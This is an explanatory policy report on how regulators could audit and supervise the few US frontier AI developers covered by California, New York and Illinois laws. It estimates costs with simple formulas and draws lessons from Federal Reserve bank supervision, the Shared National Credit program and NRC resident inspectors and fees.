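# Auditing and Supervising a Small Number of Frontier AI Developers: Cost, Sampling and Shared Documentation

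## Why the number of developers matters to a supervisor

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer medical questions and work through long tasks on a computer. Perhaps three to six US companies train models capable enough to pose severe risks, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out cyberattacks without human direction. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to document how they manage these risks. Someone then has to check the documents and the companies' conduct. The number of companies largely determines how closely an authority can do this and how much it costs.

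### Who counts as a frontier developer

Legislators use thresholds to set which developers a law covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the basic design problem as deciding which companies must meet which obligations, and treats any usable threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what officials can measure. Most AI-specific thresholds have relied on the amount of computation used to train a model, which is easier to measure than how dangerous the model is.

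Three state laws set the same thresholds for training compute and revenue: *California SB 53* (2025, in AGORA's database of AI legislation), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. They define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or started to. If the company and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, it is a large frontier developer. Only large frontier developers have the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework (the developer's written rules for assessing and reducing severe risks). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law, the newest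 of the three, on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

Congress may adopt the same threshold. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, also starts at 10^26 operations, and its sponsors are rewriting it to preserve stricter state laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported. For now there is no comprehensive federal law, as Keith (2026) noted on December 2 in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, so the state thresholds determine who has duties.

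When the California bill was still a draft with a revenue limit of $100 million, *SB 53 FAQs* named only two developers known to meet both conditions, OpenAI and xAI. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* later put the number at about five to eight, even though the final limit is higher, at $500 million. Part of the difference is probably due to method, since the first count included only developers known to meet the conditions.

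*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent checks on AI companies, uses a quite different definition. It counts a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. This boundary moves as models improve, whereas the one in the statutes stays fixed until a legislature changes it. A company can tell in advance which side of the statutory boundary a planned model will fall on.

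### Evaluation, audit and supervision

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. In an audit, an independent auditor uses non-public information to check whether a company's practices or claims meet a stated standard, such as a law or the company's own safety framework. Supervision is continuing oversight by officials who can demand information and choose what to look into.

Suppose a developer has promised to test whether each new model could help someone make pathogens. An evaluator runs the test. Some months later, an auditor checks the records to see whether the test took place before the release date and whether managers saw the result. A supervisor might read both reports, ask for the minutes of the meeting where managers approved the release, and next quarter examine a different issue, such as who inside the company can copy the model's weights (the numbers that make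 up a trained model).

Not all writers use the words this way. Brundage and colleagues also count measuring organisations as evaluation, and *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which compares auditing in nine US and EU settings, uses "audit" to include exploratory evaluations and monitoring. The definition affects cost estimates, because staffing figures for "audits" in the broader sense include work that would fall to somebody else under a narrower one.

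*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills's summary of a longer legal article, gives the fullest account of supervision for AI companies. Wills takes the model from banking and reduces it to two elements. Officials can gather information outside any formal investigation by reading internal documents, observing meetings and interviewing employees at every level. They also have discretion over how to respond, from giving informal advice to ordering a company to delay a product. Wills proposes a statute barring AI developers from certain activities, such as training above a computing threshold, unless they submit to supervision. Supervisors would start with regular reports and ask more detailed questions later, and their most severe sanction would be to withdraw a developer's licence. This goes well beyond the publishing and reporting that make up most of a developer's duties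 under the California law.

### The argument from a short list

Close supervision is expensive because it consists mostly of skilled people's time. In the most intensive form, officials follow a single institution all year and get to know its systems, managers and habits. The United States uses dedicated teams to supervise the largest banks this way and resident inspectors to supervise nuclear power plants. Eight bank holding companies receive the Federal Reserve's fullest supervision, and the country has 54 nuclear plants. The argument is that a government able to afford this for eight banks and 54 plants can also afford it for three to six AI companies.

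Besides cost, that argument rests on AI developers resembling banks and nuclear plants in ways that make periodic inspection inadequate. Firms can learn to satisfy a predictable questionnaire without becoming safer. The companies are complicated, the technology is poorly understood, and things can go wrong between scheduled visits, especially when a developer uses a new model internally before anyone outside has seen it. An accident could also do a lot of damage.

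There is some reason to be cautious about the two precedents, banking and nuclear power. A regime may exist because of politics as much as merit, and public fear of accidents probably explains some of the effort that goes into supervising nuclear plants. Banks and nuclear operators also have settled measures of risk, whereas specialists have yet to agree on how to measure the safety of a model. This is a reason to give officials discretion, but it may also mean that an extra hour of their time provides less certainty than it would at a bank.

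Once a legislature has decided to supervise frontier AI developers, their number affects how much attention each can get, but a small number doesn't show that supervision is needed. In the longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills sets three conditions for supervision: no other approach can achieve the regulatory objective, the objective outweighs the risks of giving public servants discretion, and supervision could achieve the objective. Wills holds that frontier AI developers meet all three. None of the conditions concerns the number of firms, and Wills's examples of supervised fields include food and drug safety and environmental protection, which have a great many firms.

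The number of developers may also affect who should do the auditing. Stein and colleagues scored each of their nine cases on the severity and uncertainty of the risk, the cost of verifying a firm's claims, the sensitivity of the information and the concentration of the market. Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where these scores were high, as in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, and left more to private auditors where they were low. The study measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. Six AI firms, with assumed shares of 25% for two and 12.5% for each of the other four, give 2 × 625 + 4 × 156.25 = 1,875, compared with 1,500 for nuclear power generation. The proposed mechanism is plausible even without measured AI shares. Governments hire slowly, and Stein and colleagues judge that inflexibility tolerable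 in their nuclear case because the market is so concentrated. They expect public bodies to need private help when there are many audits to do.

The same study arrives at a need for hundreds of public staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States. This figure deserves some care. The researchers counted the officials in each comparison industry and rescaled the count to an American AI industry worth $25 billion:

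| Comparison industry | Actual staff | Staff after rescaling to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |

The estimates depend mostly on the rescaling, which turns 40 officials into more than a thousand in one row and 1,200 into at most 200 in another. The rescaling also follows revenue, so growing sales would raise the estimate even if the number of developers stayed at six. Stein and colleagues call the numbers rough first approximations and concede that industry size does not necessarily match the demand for audits. Their work still gives a sense of scale. They expect that gathering evidence on a single threat will require up to a dozen auditors, and a handful of generalists could not do that for several companies at once.

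Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, list "few covered developers" among the conditions that favour safety cases over fixed rules. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer writes it and a regulator or another reviewer scrutinises it, which takes longer than checking compliance with fixed rules because every case is different. With few developers, the extra compliance cost falls on few companies, enforcement costs the regulator less, and review is likely to be quicker and more thorough. Buhl, Sett and colleagues think the condition probably holds for frontier AI, since training takes so much computing power, capital and expertise, but they are unsure whether it will last.

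### What supervision costs in total and per firm

Some of a supervisor's costs do not depend on how many firms it oversees. It needs specialists in biology and computer security, secure rooms and networks, lawyers, and methods for testing models, whether it has five firms to watch or fifty. Call this fixed cost F. Other costs recur with every firm, chiefly the salaries of the people who read that firm's documents and question its staff. Call this v, and the number of firms n. Then

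total cost = F + nv

and, if the firms split the bill equally,

each firm's share = F/n + v.

In an invented example, the fixed cost F is $20 million a year and the added cost per firm v is $3 million. Supervising five firms then costs $35 million in total, or $7 million each, while supervising fifty costs $170 million, or $3.4 million each. The total is lower with five firms, but each pays more because its share of the fixed cost is $4 million rather than $400,000. If one of the five drops below the threshold, the cost to each of the other four rises to $8 million.

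The same formula shows why officials can examine each firm in more depth when there are few firms. If they examined every firm five times as thoroughly, v would rise to $15 million.

| Firms | Total, v = $3 million | Share per firm | Total, v = $15 million | Share per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $35 million | $7.0 million | $95 million | $19.0 million |
| 10 | $50 million | $5.0 million | $170 million | $17.0 million |
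| 50 | $170 million | $3.4 million | $770 million | $15.4 million |

For $170 million, in other words, the authority can watch fifty firms lightly or ten firms closely.

Whether the share is a burden depends on the firm's revenue. A $7 million bill is 1.4% of revenue for a company that has just passed the $500 million mark and 0.014% for one with $50 billion. An equal split is therefore hard on the smallest firm on the list, and how an authority divides its costs matters as much as the total. Under New York's law, large frontier developers pay "pro rata" shares of the cost of administering it. These figures exclude what a company spends on its own staff to answer the supervisor's questions.

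The formula simplifies real costs. A firm with many models takes longer to examine than a firm with one, and v depends on how much certainty the authority wants. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to cost more at higher levels of assurance, because auditors verify more for themselves.

### Two ways to save effort

One way to lower v is to examine a sample. For example, an official can check whether a developer investigates warnings from its monitoring systems without reading every warning. A random sample lets the official estimate how often staff skipped the investigation, and the company cannot predict which files will be chosen. A risk-based sample targets the files where problems seem most likely or most serious, but it doesn't represent the rest. Inspectors of company auditors routinely face this choice, and the mathematics is well understood.

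If there are only five developers, it makes little sense to inspect two and draw conclusions about the other three, so a supervisor has to sample records within each company. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for national and international AI institutions, puts frontier training runs at one or two a year for each of the few companies capable of them, so a supervisor can examine every run. It can then sample the test results, access logs and incident files, which are plentiful.

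Another way to save work is to use one document many times. If California, New York and Illinois each want an account of a new model's risks, the developer can write it once and all three authorities can read it. The state laws already allow something close to this, since a developer may put the required information in its system card, the report on tests, risks and safeguards that it publishes with a model. Authorities can also share reviews, so that one team reads the document and the others rely on its findings. But if that team makes a mistake, the others will repeat it, because they haven't checked the evidence themselves.

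### Capture, evasion and a longer list

Regulatory capture is the tendency of a regulator to serve the interests of the firms it oversees over the public's. It can be material, as when an official goes easy on a company in the hope of a well-paid job there. It can also be cultural, as when officials who spend their days with a firm's staff, and admire them, come to share their views. Supervision is more exposed to both than rule enforcement, because supervisors use their own judgement and do much of their work in confidence. Wills thinks the danger is especially serious where firms can pay far more than the state.

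Officials are probably more likely to grow too close to the firms they supervise when there are only a few developers. An official who has spent five years learning how one developer works has knowledge that is worth most to that developer, and could take it to only a few other places. Bank and nuclear supervisors have developed remedies, including rotating staff between firms, requiring a waiting period before an official may join a supervised company, and asking all firms the same question at once in examinations. Rotation loses some of the familiarity that dedicated teams are meant to build.

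Fixed rules may not prevent industry from influencing a supervisor. Buhl and colleagues observe that case-by-case review leaves more room for undue favours, but that industry may find it easier to lobby over the writing of rules. Officials can also overreach, by using their discretion arbitrarily or letting their remit expand until the gravest risks get less attention.

A company can also hide things from its supervisor. The supervisor can read company email, but employees can talk in person without leaving a record. Even a large supervisory team depends on the company to find, sort and summarise most of what it sees. The usual answer is that the two sides deal with each other repeatedly, so a company that hides something invites deeper and costlier investigation, and an official who makes needless demands loses cooperation. This gives companies a reason to be candid about ordinary failings,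 but a weaker one to disclose a failing serious enough to stop a product. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, with auditors able to rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

The third worry is that the list will grow. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, concluded from its projections that regulators who set a fixed computing threshold must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. The state laws' revenue test slows the growth in the number of heavily regulated firms, but it does not address capable models from smaller companies. According to the opening findings of the California statute in AGORA, smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, and more legislation may then be necessary.

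Models with public weights are the hardest to supervise. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimated that they were six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. That gap would fall within the one-year margin that Brundage and colleagues use to define the frontier, although they measure the margin across a broad range of abilities and write mainly about closed models. Officials can still question the original developer before release. After release, anyone can copy and alter the model, and, as *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out, there is no company for a supervisor to work inside.

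Raising the threshold would keep the list of developers short and the office affordable, but it could drop developers whose models are still dangerous. The alternative is a tiered system with close supervision for a few firms and lighter reporting for the rest, much as bank regulators supervise the largest groups most intensively. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the state's definitions, which are currently based on computation and revenue and include no direct measure of what a model can do.

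## United States banks: dedicated teams and shared loan reviews

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises banks in tiers, with dedicated teams for the largest firms. With two other federal agencies, it also reviews large loans once on behalf of all the banks that share them. A supervisor of AI developers could use both practices. The evidence on the dedicated teams is unusually good because bank supervisors record their working hours.

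### A team for each of the largest firms

*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) is the most detailed account of these teams. It was written by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, one of twelve regional Reserve Banks that carry out the supervision, and draws on the New York Fed's staffing records for 2014 and conversations with supervisors. The paper describes the system from the inside and does not evaluate whether it works.

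Each of the largest firms in the New York district had a team the equivalent of 8 to 21 full-time staff, and the average was 12. On average, another nine specialists in particular risks, such as bad loans or a shortage of cash, worked with each team, bringing the average to about 21 people per firm. Supervising five AI developers with the same staffing would take roughly a hundred people, not counting management, operations and policy staff. New York's supervision department employed about 675 people at the end of 2014, and 138 of them worked in those areas, including about 40 new recruits in training. Some of these are fixed costs that a supervisor of AI developers would also have.

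A senior officer leads each team and deals directly with the firm's chief executive and board. Other members follow the firm's finances, its main businesses, or its governance and operations. The firm remains responsible for managing its own risks, while the team checks that the firm does this well and forms its own view of the firm's financial strength.

The team can ask for any report the firm produces, and receives many of them daily, weekly, monthly or quarterly. Nobody could read them all closely, so staff look mainly for changes. Reports to senior managers and the board are especially useful because they show what the decision makers knew. Team members also ask several managers the same question, since inconsistent answers can signal trouble.

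Routine monitoring of this kind, together with administration and other tasks, took up about 60% of recorded time in 2014. Closer work took up the rest, with 16% going to programmes covering many firms at once, 13% to formal examinations of single firms and 11% to less formal investigations. Examiners begin a formal examination with a letter requesting information and a memo setting out the questions. They then test the firm's practices, sometimes down to individual transactions, present their findings to the firm and send it a report. Teams often prefer an informal investigation, which can cover the same topics sooner.

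The senior officer plans this work a year ahead, starting from the main risks at the firm. For the largest firms, a central committee sets the final priorities and reviews the plan twice a year. Ideally, the plan leaves time for unexpected issues. The firm doesn't see the plan, so its managers can't prepare only for the topics examiners have chosen.

Much of the closer work compares firms. In 2016, for instance, the Federal Reserve's annual review of capital planning (how banks make sure they can absorb losses) covered 33 banks. Specialists from different teams also meet, usually weekly, to share what they have seen. A supervisor of AI developers could likewise ask all five in the same month how they decide a model's safeguards are good enough for release. Where no official standard exists, the supervisor could compare the firms' answers with each other, although this might not reveal a weakness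 that all five share.

The Federal Reserve limits supervisory staff to five years with one firm, except in special circumstances. The senior officers supervising New York's largest firms have moved on after an average of 2.3 years. The teams' share of hours spent on site fell from about 90% in the decade before 2014 to about 55% in 2014, as remote access to the firms' systems improved. A supervisor of AI developers could probably do most of its reading remotely too, though it might have to examine the most sensitive material, such as model weights, on the developer's premises.

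### How supervisors divide their hours

*Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2021) examines what this attention achieves. It combines the hours that Federal Reserve supervisors logged between 1998 and 2014 with the finances and confidential ratings of about 770 bank holding companies with assets of at least $1 billion. The ratings run from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The average company received about 1,500 hours a year, or three-quarters of one supervisor's time. A bank rated 3 received nearly four times as many hours as a bank of the same size rated 1.

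Supervisors spend more time at banks they already worry about, so a simple comparison of hours with outcomes could make supervision look useless or even harmful. The economists therefore looked for differences in attention that had little to do with a bank's condition. A bank gets fewer hours when other banks in its district need more. The biggest banks in each district get more attention than banks of the same size that are not among the biggest in their own districts. Small, simple, well-rated banks need an examination only every other year, so their hours rise and fall on a schedule.

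Using these differences, the economists estimate that doubling the hours at a bank lowers its chance of failing or being rated 4 or 5 in the following year by 2.3 percentage points. The average chance was 5.3%. At the riskiest banks, the reduction is about 8 points. The simple comparison shows almost no effect. More supervision also seems to make banks' lending and investments safer, which supports the idea that the hours themselves make a difference.

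The economists then separated the hours a bank needs from the hours supervisors choose to give it. In their model

hours = e^s × A^α,

where A is the bank's assets, s is the intensity of supervision, and α (alpha) measures how quickly the work grows with size. If α were 1, a bank twice as large would need twice the hours for the same result. The estimates of α are 0.52, 0.60 and 0.76, depending on whether the outcome is serious trouble, failure or low profits, and only the first two are clearly below 1. With α at 0.6, doubling a bank's assets multiplies the necessary hours by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. Splitting one bank into two equal halves raises the total by about a third, because 2 × 0.5^0.6 is about 1.3.

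In practice, supervisors give large banks more time than this. A 2016 post on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, estimated that a bank twice the size gets 62% more hours. The 2021 paper estimates the increase at between about 74% and nearly 100%, depending on whether the calculation allows separately for extra attention to banks with more than $10 billion in assets. The economists' explanation is that supervisors care disproportionately about trouble at large banks because it can spread.

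If the exponent of 0.6 also held for AI developers, a developer one-tenth the size of another would still need a quarter of the supervisory hours, or two and a half times as many per dollar of business. The true figure could be higher, because a developer's revenue is a worse guide to how dangerous its models are than a bank's assets are to the damage its failure would do.

After the financial crisis of 2007–09, the Federal Reserve increased its supervisory staff by about half and shifted its attention toward large banks. For a given size and rating, supervisory hours rose by roughly 90% at banks with more than $10 billion in assets and fell by roughly 20% at smaller ones. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend simulated a reversal of this shift and estimated that the shift had made large banks safer and smaller banks riskier, and had raised the average risk across all banks. The Federal Reserve may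 still have chosen well, because the failure of one very large bank can damage many others. An AI office that assigned all its staff to the leading developers could likewise miss trouble at those just below the threshold.

The paper ends with a rough calculation that raising the Federal Reserve's supervisory budget by 1% would have cost $16 million in 2017 and reduced the expected costs of bank failures by about $270 million. The second figure is probably too high, because it applies the average effect on the chance of failure to all $19 trillion of bank assets, and most of the banks used to estimate that average are small. Only one of the districts' top banks failed in the sample.

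### One rating for a shared loan

Several lenders often fund a large loan together, and one of them, the agent bank, arranges or administers it for the rest. If each lender's supervisor assessed the borrower separately, the supervisors would repeat each other's work and might disagree. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) have therefore run the Shared National Credit program since 1977. The program is meant to review and classify such loans efficiently and consistently, according to the OCC's *Shared National Credit Report* (2025).

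A loan of $100 million or more qualifies if at least three unrelated, federally supervised institutions share it, or if the original lender sells parts of it to at least two others. The minimum was $20 million until 2018, and the increase removed many smaller loans from the programme.

The agencies then choose which loans to examine based on risk. According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue 2025 Shared National Credit Program report* (2026), the 2025 reviews, in the first and third quarters, concentrated on borrowers in difficulty and on leveraged loans (broadly, loans to companies that already carry heavy debt). The agencies' published results don't include the share of loans that examiners looked at, so a reader can't tell how much of the overall results is based on the examiners' own work.

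Finally, each loan gets a rating on a common scale. The table gives the definitions and the amounts from the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Shared National Credit (SNC) Program* (2026). Commitments include money that lenders have promised but not yet paid out.

| Rating | Meaning | Commitments, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | In good standing | $6,318.5 billion |
| Special mention | Potential weakness that needs managers' close attention | $155.3 billion |
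| Substandard | Clear weakness; the lender may lose some money | $401.0 billion |
| Doubtful | Full repayment highly questionable | $21.6 billion |
| Loss | Uncollectible; the lender should write it off | $14.8 billion |

The agencies give each shared loan one rating, which applies to every lender's share. Suppose five banks each hold $100 million of a $500 million loan. If the agencies rate the loan substandard, each bank has $100 million of substandard lending. The agencies review the loan once instead of five times, and all five banks get the same official rating for it.

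The 2025 report covers 6,857 borrowers and 11,952 loans and credit lines, with commitments of $6.9 trillion. Loans rated below pass made up 8.6% of the total, down from 9.1% a year earlier, mostly because lenders had made new commitments rather than because existing loans had improved. US banks held 45% of all commitments but only 22% of those rated below pass, while nonbank lenders held 21% and 61%, respectively. The agencies can make this comparison because the ratings mean the same thing whoever holds the loan.

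The years around the financial crisis show the risk of relying on a single review. Loans rated below pass were about 5% of commitments in 2007, about the same as in 2006, but about 22% in 2009. The recession explains much of the rise, since many borrowers were sound until their customers stopped spending. Still, banks and supervisors could see little sign of the rise in the earlier ratings, and no lender had a second official opinion.

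### What would carry over to AI models

The programme works because the lenders share the same loan, so the borrower and its chances of repaying are the same whichever bank an examiner visits. The three agencies have also agreed on what "substandard" means.

AI supervisors already have the same model to review, since a developer usually offers one model in every state. They would still have to agree on which version to review, because developers update their models and may apply different safeguards for different customers.

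AI supervision lacks a common rating scale, because each large developer writes its own safety framework and the field has no settled measure of safety. Loan examiners have also had far more chances to learn from their mistakes, because the programme covers thousands of borrowers every year and each one either pays or falls behind. An AI supervisor will see only a handful of new frontier models a year and, if things go well, will have no catastrophes to check its ratings against.

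A review of a model would also leave out much of what a supervisor needs to know about the company, such as who can copy the model's weights. Another banking practice may be more useful here. A large banking group often contains companies with their own supervisors, and federal law requires the Federal Reserve to rely on those supervisors' examination reports as far as possible. Its staff also meet the other agencies regularly to exchange plans and findings, as Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues describe. State AI offices could share reports and findings in this way without a common scale. An official in New York could read a report from Illinois, see what evidence it rests on and decide what still needs checking. The states would need legal permission to exchange confidential information, and examiners would have to explain their reasoning in the reports as well as give a verdict.

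### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. It had put much of its money into long-term securities, which lost value as interest rates rose, and 94% of its deposits were above the deposit insurance limit. On March 8 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling securities. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on March 10, according to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*.

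The central finding of a review by the consulting firm Starling is that Federal Reserve staff knew, or should have known, about Silicon Valley Bank's main weaknesses by March 2022 but did not act promptly and decisively to make the bank fix them. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, announced the review's first results on September 18, 2026. *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (NBC Palm Springs, 2026) reported that some staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain of being right, and that it was unclear who had the authority to decide.

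Senator Elizabeth Warren had already called for an investigation into the choice of Starling because of its connections to Randal Quarles, a former head of supervision whom the review clears of causing the delays. The review offers little new evidence so far. Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, describes its first results as an assessment of three earlier government reviews. An earlier Federal Reserve review, under Bowman's predecessor Michael Barr, reached different conclusions about the effect of looser banking rules from 2018. The two reviews agree that supervisors were slow but disagree about why.

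Silicon Valley Bank was not one of the very large firms with the fullest supervision, so its failure doesn't directly test that arrangement. But the largest firms have also been slow to fix problems. Between January 2011 and November 2014, the New York Fed and its partners issued about 1,500 findings to the largest firms in the district, well over a hundred per firm. By the end of that period, about half of the ordinary findings were still open, after an average of 1.7 years. Firms had taken an average of 1.4 years to fix the ones they resolved. About 50 findings that required immediate attention were also still open, after an average of 1.8 years.

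Silicon Valley Bank failed about twelve months after its weaknesses should have been clear, which is less than the 1.4 years a large firm typically took to resolve an ordinary finding. AI developers move faster than banks, and a company that trains one or two frontier models a year could replace a faulty model in that time, before correcting the fault. An AI supervisor would need short deadlines and an official with clear authority to enforce them, in addition to good access to information.

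The Federal Reserve now requires unresolved concerns to be reported directly to senior officials every month. In October 2026 Bowman announced a plan to organise supervision in five regions, each with one accountable leader, and criticised the many committees involved in decisions as a source of "plausible deniability", according to The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*. Examiners would stay where they are and keep their current banks, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026). Having one accountable leader per region should make it easier to see who failed to act. But removing committees carries some risk, because they help supervisors treat firms consistently and make it harder for a company to win over a single official.

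It is uncertain whether examiners will become bolder. Supervisors removed some from their work or sidelined them after banks complained to Bowman, according to people quoted in Mint's *How Trump's ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight*. Bowman says she wants examiners to focus on serious financial risks rather than paperwork. But if examiners come to believe that pressing a bank hard will damage their careers, they will have a new reason for the caution that the Starling review criticised.

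### The staff cuts of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 Bowman announced that the Federal Reserve would shrink its supervision and regulation division from nearly 500 authorised posts to about 350 by the end of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025). The Federal Reserve as a whole plans a 10% cut by 2027, according to Banking Dive. Most of the division's reduction is meant to come from retirements and voluntary departures, so managers have less control over which expertise the division loses.

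The cut affects the division in Washington, but the regional Reserve Banks employ the people who conduct most examinations. Bowman told a House committee in June 2026 that the number of examiners nationwide had not fallen, according to the Brazilian news report *Bowman nega ter diminuído equipe de supervisão do Fed* (2026), so the dedicated teams may be largely intact. However, the head of the division has traditionally chaired the committee that coordinates supervision of the largest firms, and the division's officials help prepare the most serious enforcement actions. A smaller staff could slow decisions on supervision and enforcement, unless the simpler structure saves as much time as Bowman expects.

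Bowman also said that bank mergers are reducing the number of institutions and that staffing will eventually adapt. The estimates of scale effects partly support this, since one merged bank needs fewer supervisory hours than two separate banks for the same result. But the merged bank's failure would also do more harm, which is a reason to supervise it more intensively.

Barr, who remained on the Federal Reserve's board, warned that the cuts would make it harder for supervisors to act quickly and forcefully, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount* (2025). He said that building up their capacity had taken nearly a decade. Research on supervisory hours by Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend also suggests that staffing recovers slowly. They found that after the financial crisis the Federal Reserve took until 2014 to bring its staff back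 into line with its workload. They estimate that if it had started 2007 with its 2014 staff, bank distress during the crisis and its immediate aftermath would have been about 10% lower.

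## Nuclear power plants: resident inspectors and fees that recover costs

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects US nuclear plants, keeps at least two of its own inspectors at every operating plant. It charges the industry for most of its work, partly by the hour and partly through an annual fee that is the same for every large reactor. The annual fee divides a fixed cost among a limited number of payers.

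### Inspectors who work at the plant

The programme began as a trial in 1974, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*. Two inspectors covered four reactor sites between them. *Is It Working*, an early report by Congress's audit office, describes how the commissioners approved the idea after a study in 1977 and sent the first residents to 20 sites. The aim was to improve inspection by having officials check things on site. The programme predates the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which led to many other safety reforms.

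On a typical day a resident visits the control room, reads the operators' log, watches operators at work, walks through part of the plant and observes tests or repairs, according to the NRC. Residents also check whether the reactor is within its licensed power and whether staff are following the rules that apply when safety equipment is out of service. They use this routine watching to decide what to inspect, and the NRC doesn't count it as inspection. Specialists from regional offices visit to examine subjects such as radiation protection and security.

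Some evidence suggests that routine inspections find more than periodic team inspections. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), a paper by the NRC's most senior staff official, reviewed ten years of findings about how well plants identify and fix their own problems. Of the 972 findings, 12 ranked above the lowest level of seriousness. None of the 12 came from the team inspection conducted at each plant every two years specifically to assess how well it identified and fixed problems. However, 12 is a small number, and inspectors spend many more hours on routine work than on team inspections.

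Like the Federal Reserve, the NRC has limited how long its staff stay in one post. In 1997 resident inspectors had to relocate after five years. The NRC (1997) thought the rule had helped keep them objective, but it planned to try seven years because longer stays build experience. The agency's inspection manual has a separate chapter on inspectors' objectivity, revised in March 2025. California's proposal to place reviewers inside AI companies would involve the same trade-off between objectivity and experience. Resident posts are also difficult to keep filled. According to the NRC, seven resident offices fell below 90% of full staffing in 2025.

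### How many items to inspect

Every plant gets the same basic set of inspections, which the NRC calls the baseline. It covers seven areas of safety, from preventing accidents to physical security. Each area has written procedures, and each procedure sets a minimum number of samples, meaning individual tests, repairs, rooms or records that an inspector examines. The table gives the numbers for most sites from two NRC procedures, *Testing and Maintenance of Equipment Important to Risk* (2026) and *Maintenance Risk Assessments and Emergent Work Control* (2026).

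| Subject | Minimum samples a year | Budgeted range | Budgeted hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of important equipment | 30–35 per site | 34–47 | 181–207 |
| Control of risk during maintenance, one reactor | 10 | 10–20 | 65–115 |
| Control of risk during maintenance, two reactors | 12 | 12–22 | 75–125 |

A site with two reactors needs only two more maintenance samples than a site with one. As with banks, inspection work grows more slowly than the size of the site.

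Inspectors choose samples by risk. They start from a probabilistic risk assessment, a calculation of how equipment failures and human errors could combine to damage the reactor core, and how likely each combination is. They use it to identify which pumps, valves and power supplies matter most, then adjust their choice to what is happening at the plant that month. They can inspect more than the minimum number of samples if the plant is performing badly or the work is especially risky. If the only work available to inspect has no safety significance, they can omit the sample and record why.

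The NRC's *Risk-Informed Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) describes the baseline as "indicative and not diagnostic." It should reveal signs of trouble, and inspectors then look for the cause in a further inspection. This purpose doesn't require estimating what share of a plant's equipment is faulty, which samples chosen by risk can't show.

Inspectors rate each finding green (very low safety significance), white, yellow or red. Plants also report their own performance indicators, such as unplanned shutdowns, which the NRC rates on the same colour scale. The NRC then uses a table of thresholds, the Action Matrix, to decide how to respond. A plant whose results are all green gets only the baseline inspections. According to the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), a white, yellow or red result generally leads to a supplemental inspection, which becomes broader and deeper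 as the problems grow more serious. The NRC can also send a special team after a serious event, whether or not the operator was at fault.

In January 2026 the commissioners changed the matrix so that white findings a plant identifies itself no longer count towards a supplemental inspection, although inspectors still follow them up (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). This gives operators a reason to look for their own faults and report them, but a plant with a series of self-reported problems may get less attention than it needs.

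### Hourly charges and the annual fee

Federal law requires the NRC to recover about 100% of its budget from the companies it regulates, apart from the cost of activities Congress has excluded. The budget for the 2026 fiscal year is $971.5 million, of which $152.6 million is excluded. After small billing adjustments, the agency has to raise $818.8 million. It expects $188.2 million from hourly charges and $630.6 million from annual fees, according to *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

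The hourly charges pay for work on behalf of one company, such as inspecting its plant or reviewing its application. The rate is $337. The NRC adds up staff pay, programme support and general overheads, then divides the total by the hours its front-line staff can spend on direct work:

$788.9 million / 2,343,090 hours = $337 an hour.

More than half of the $337 rate is support and overheads. The rate rose from $318 in 2025 even though the costs in the calculation fell by 3.3%. The NRC expected to have about 121 fewer front-line staff, mostly because of resignations, so it had fewer hours over which to spread overheads that had barely changed. An AI office that lost staff would have the same problem, and it would probably be worse because a small office has fewer hours to begin with.

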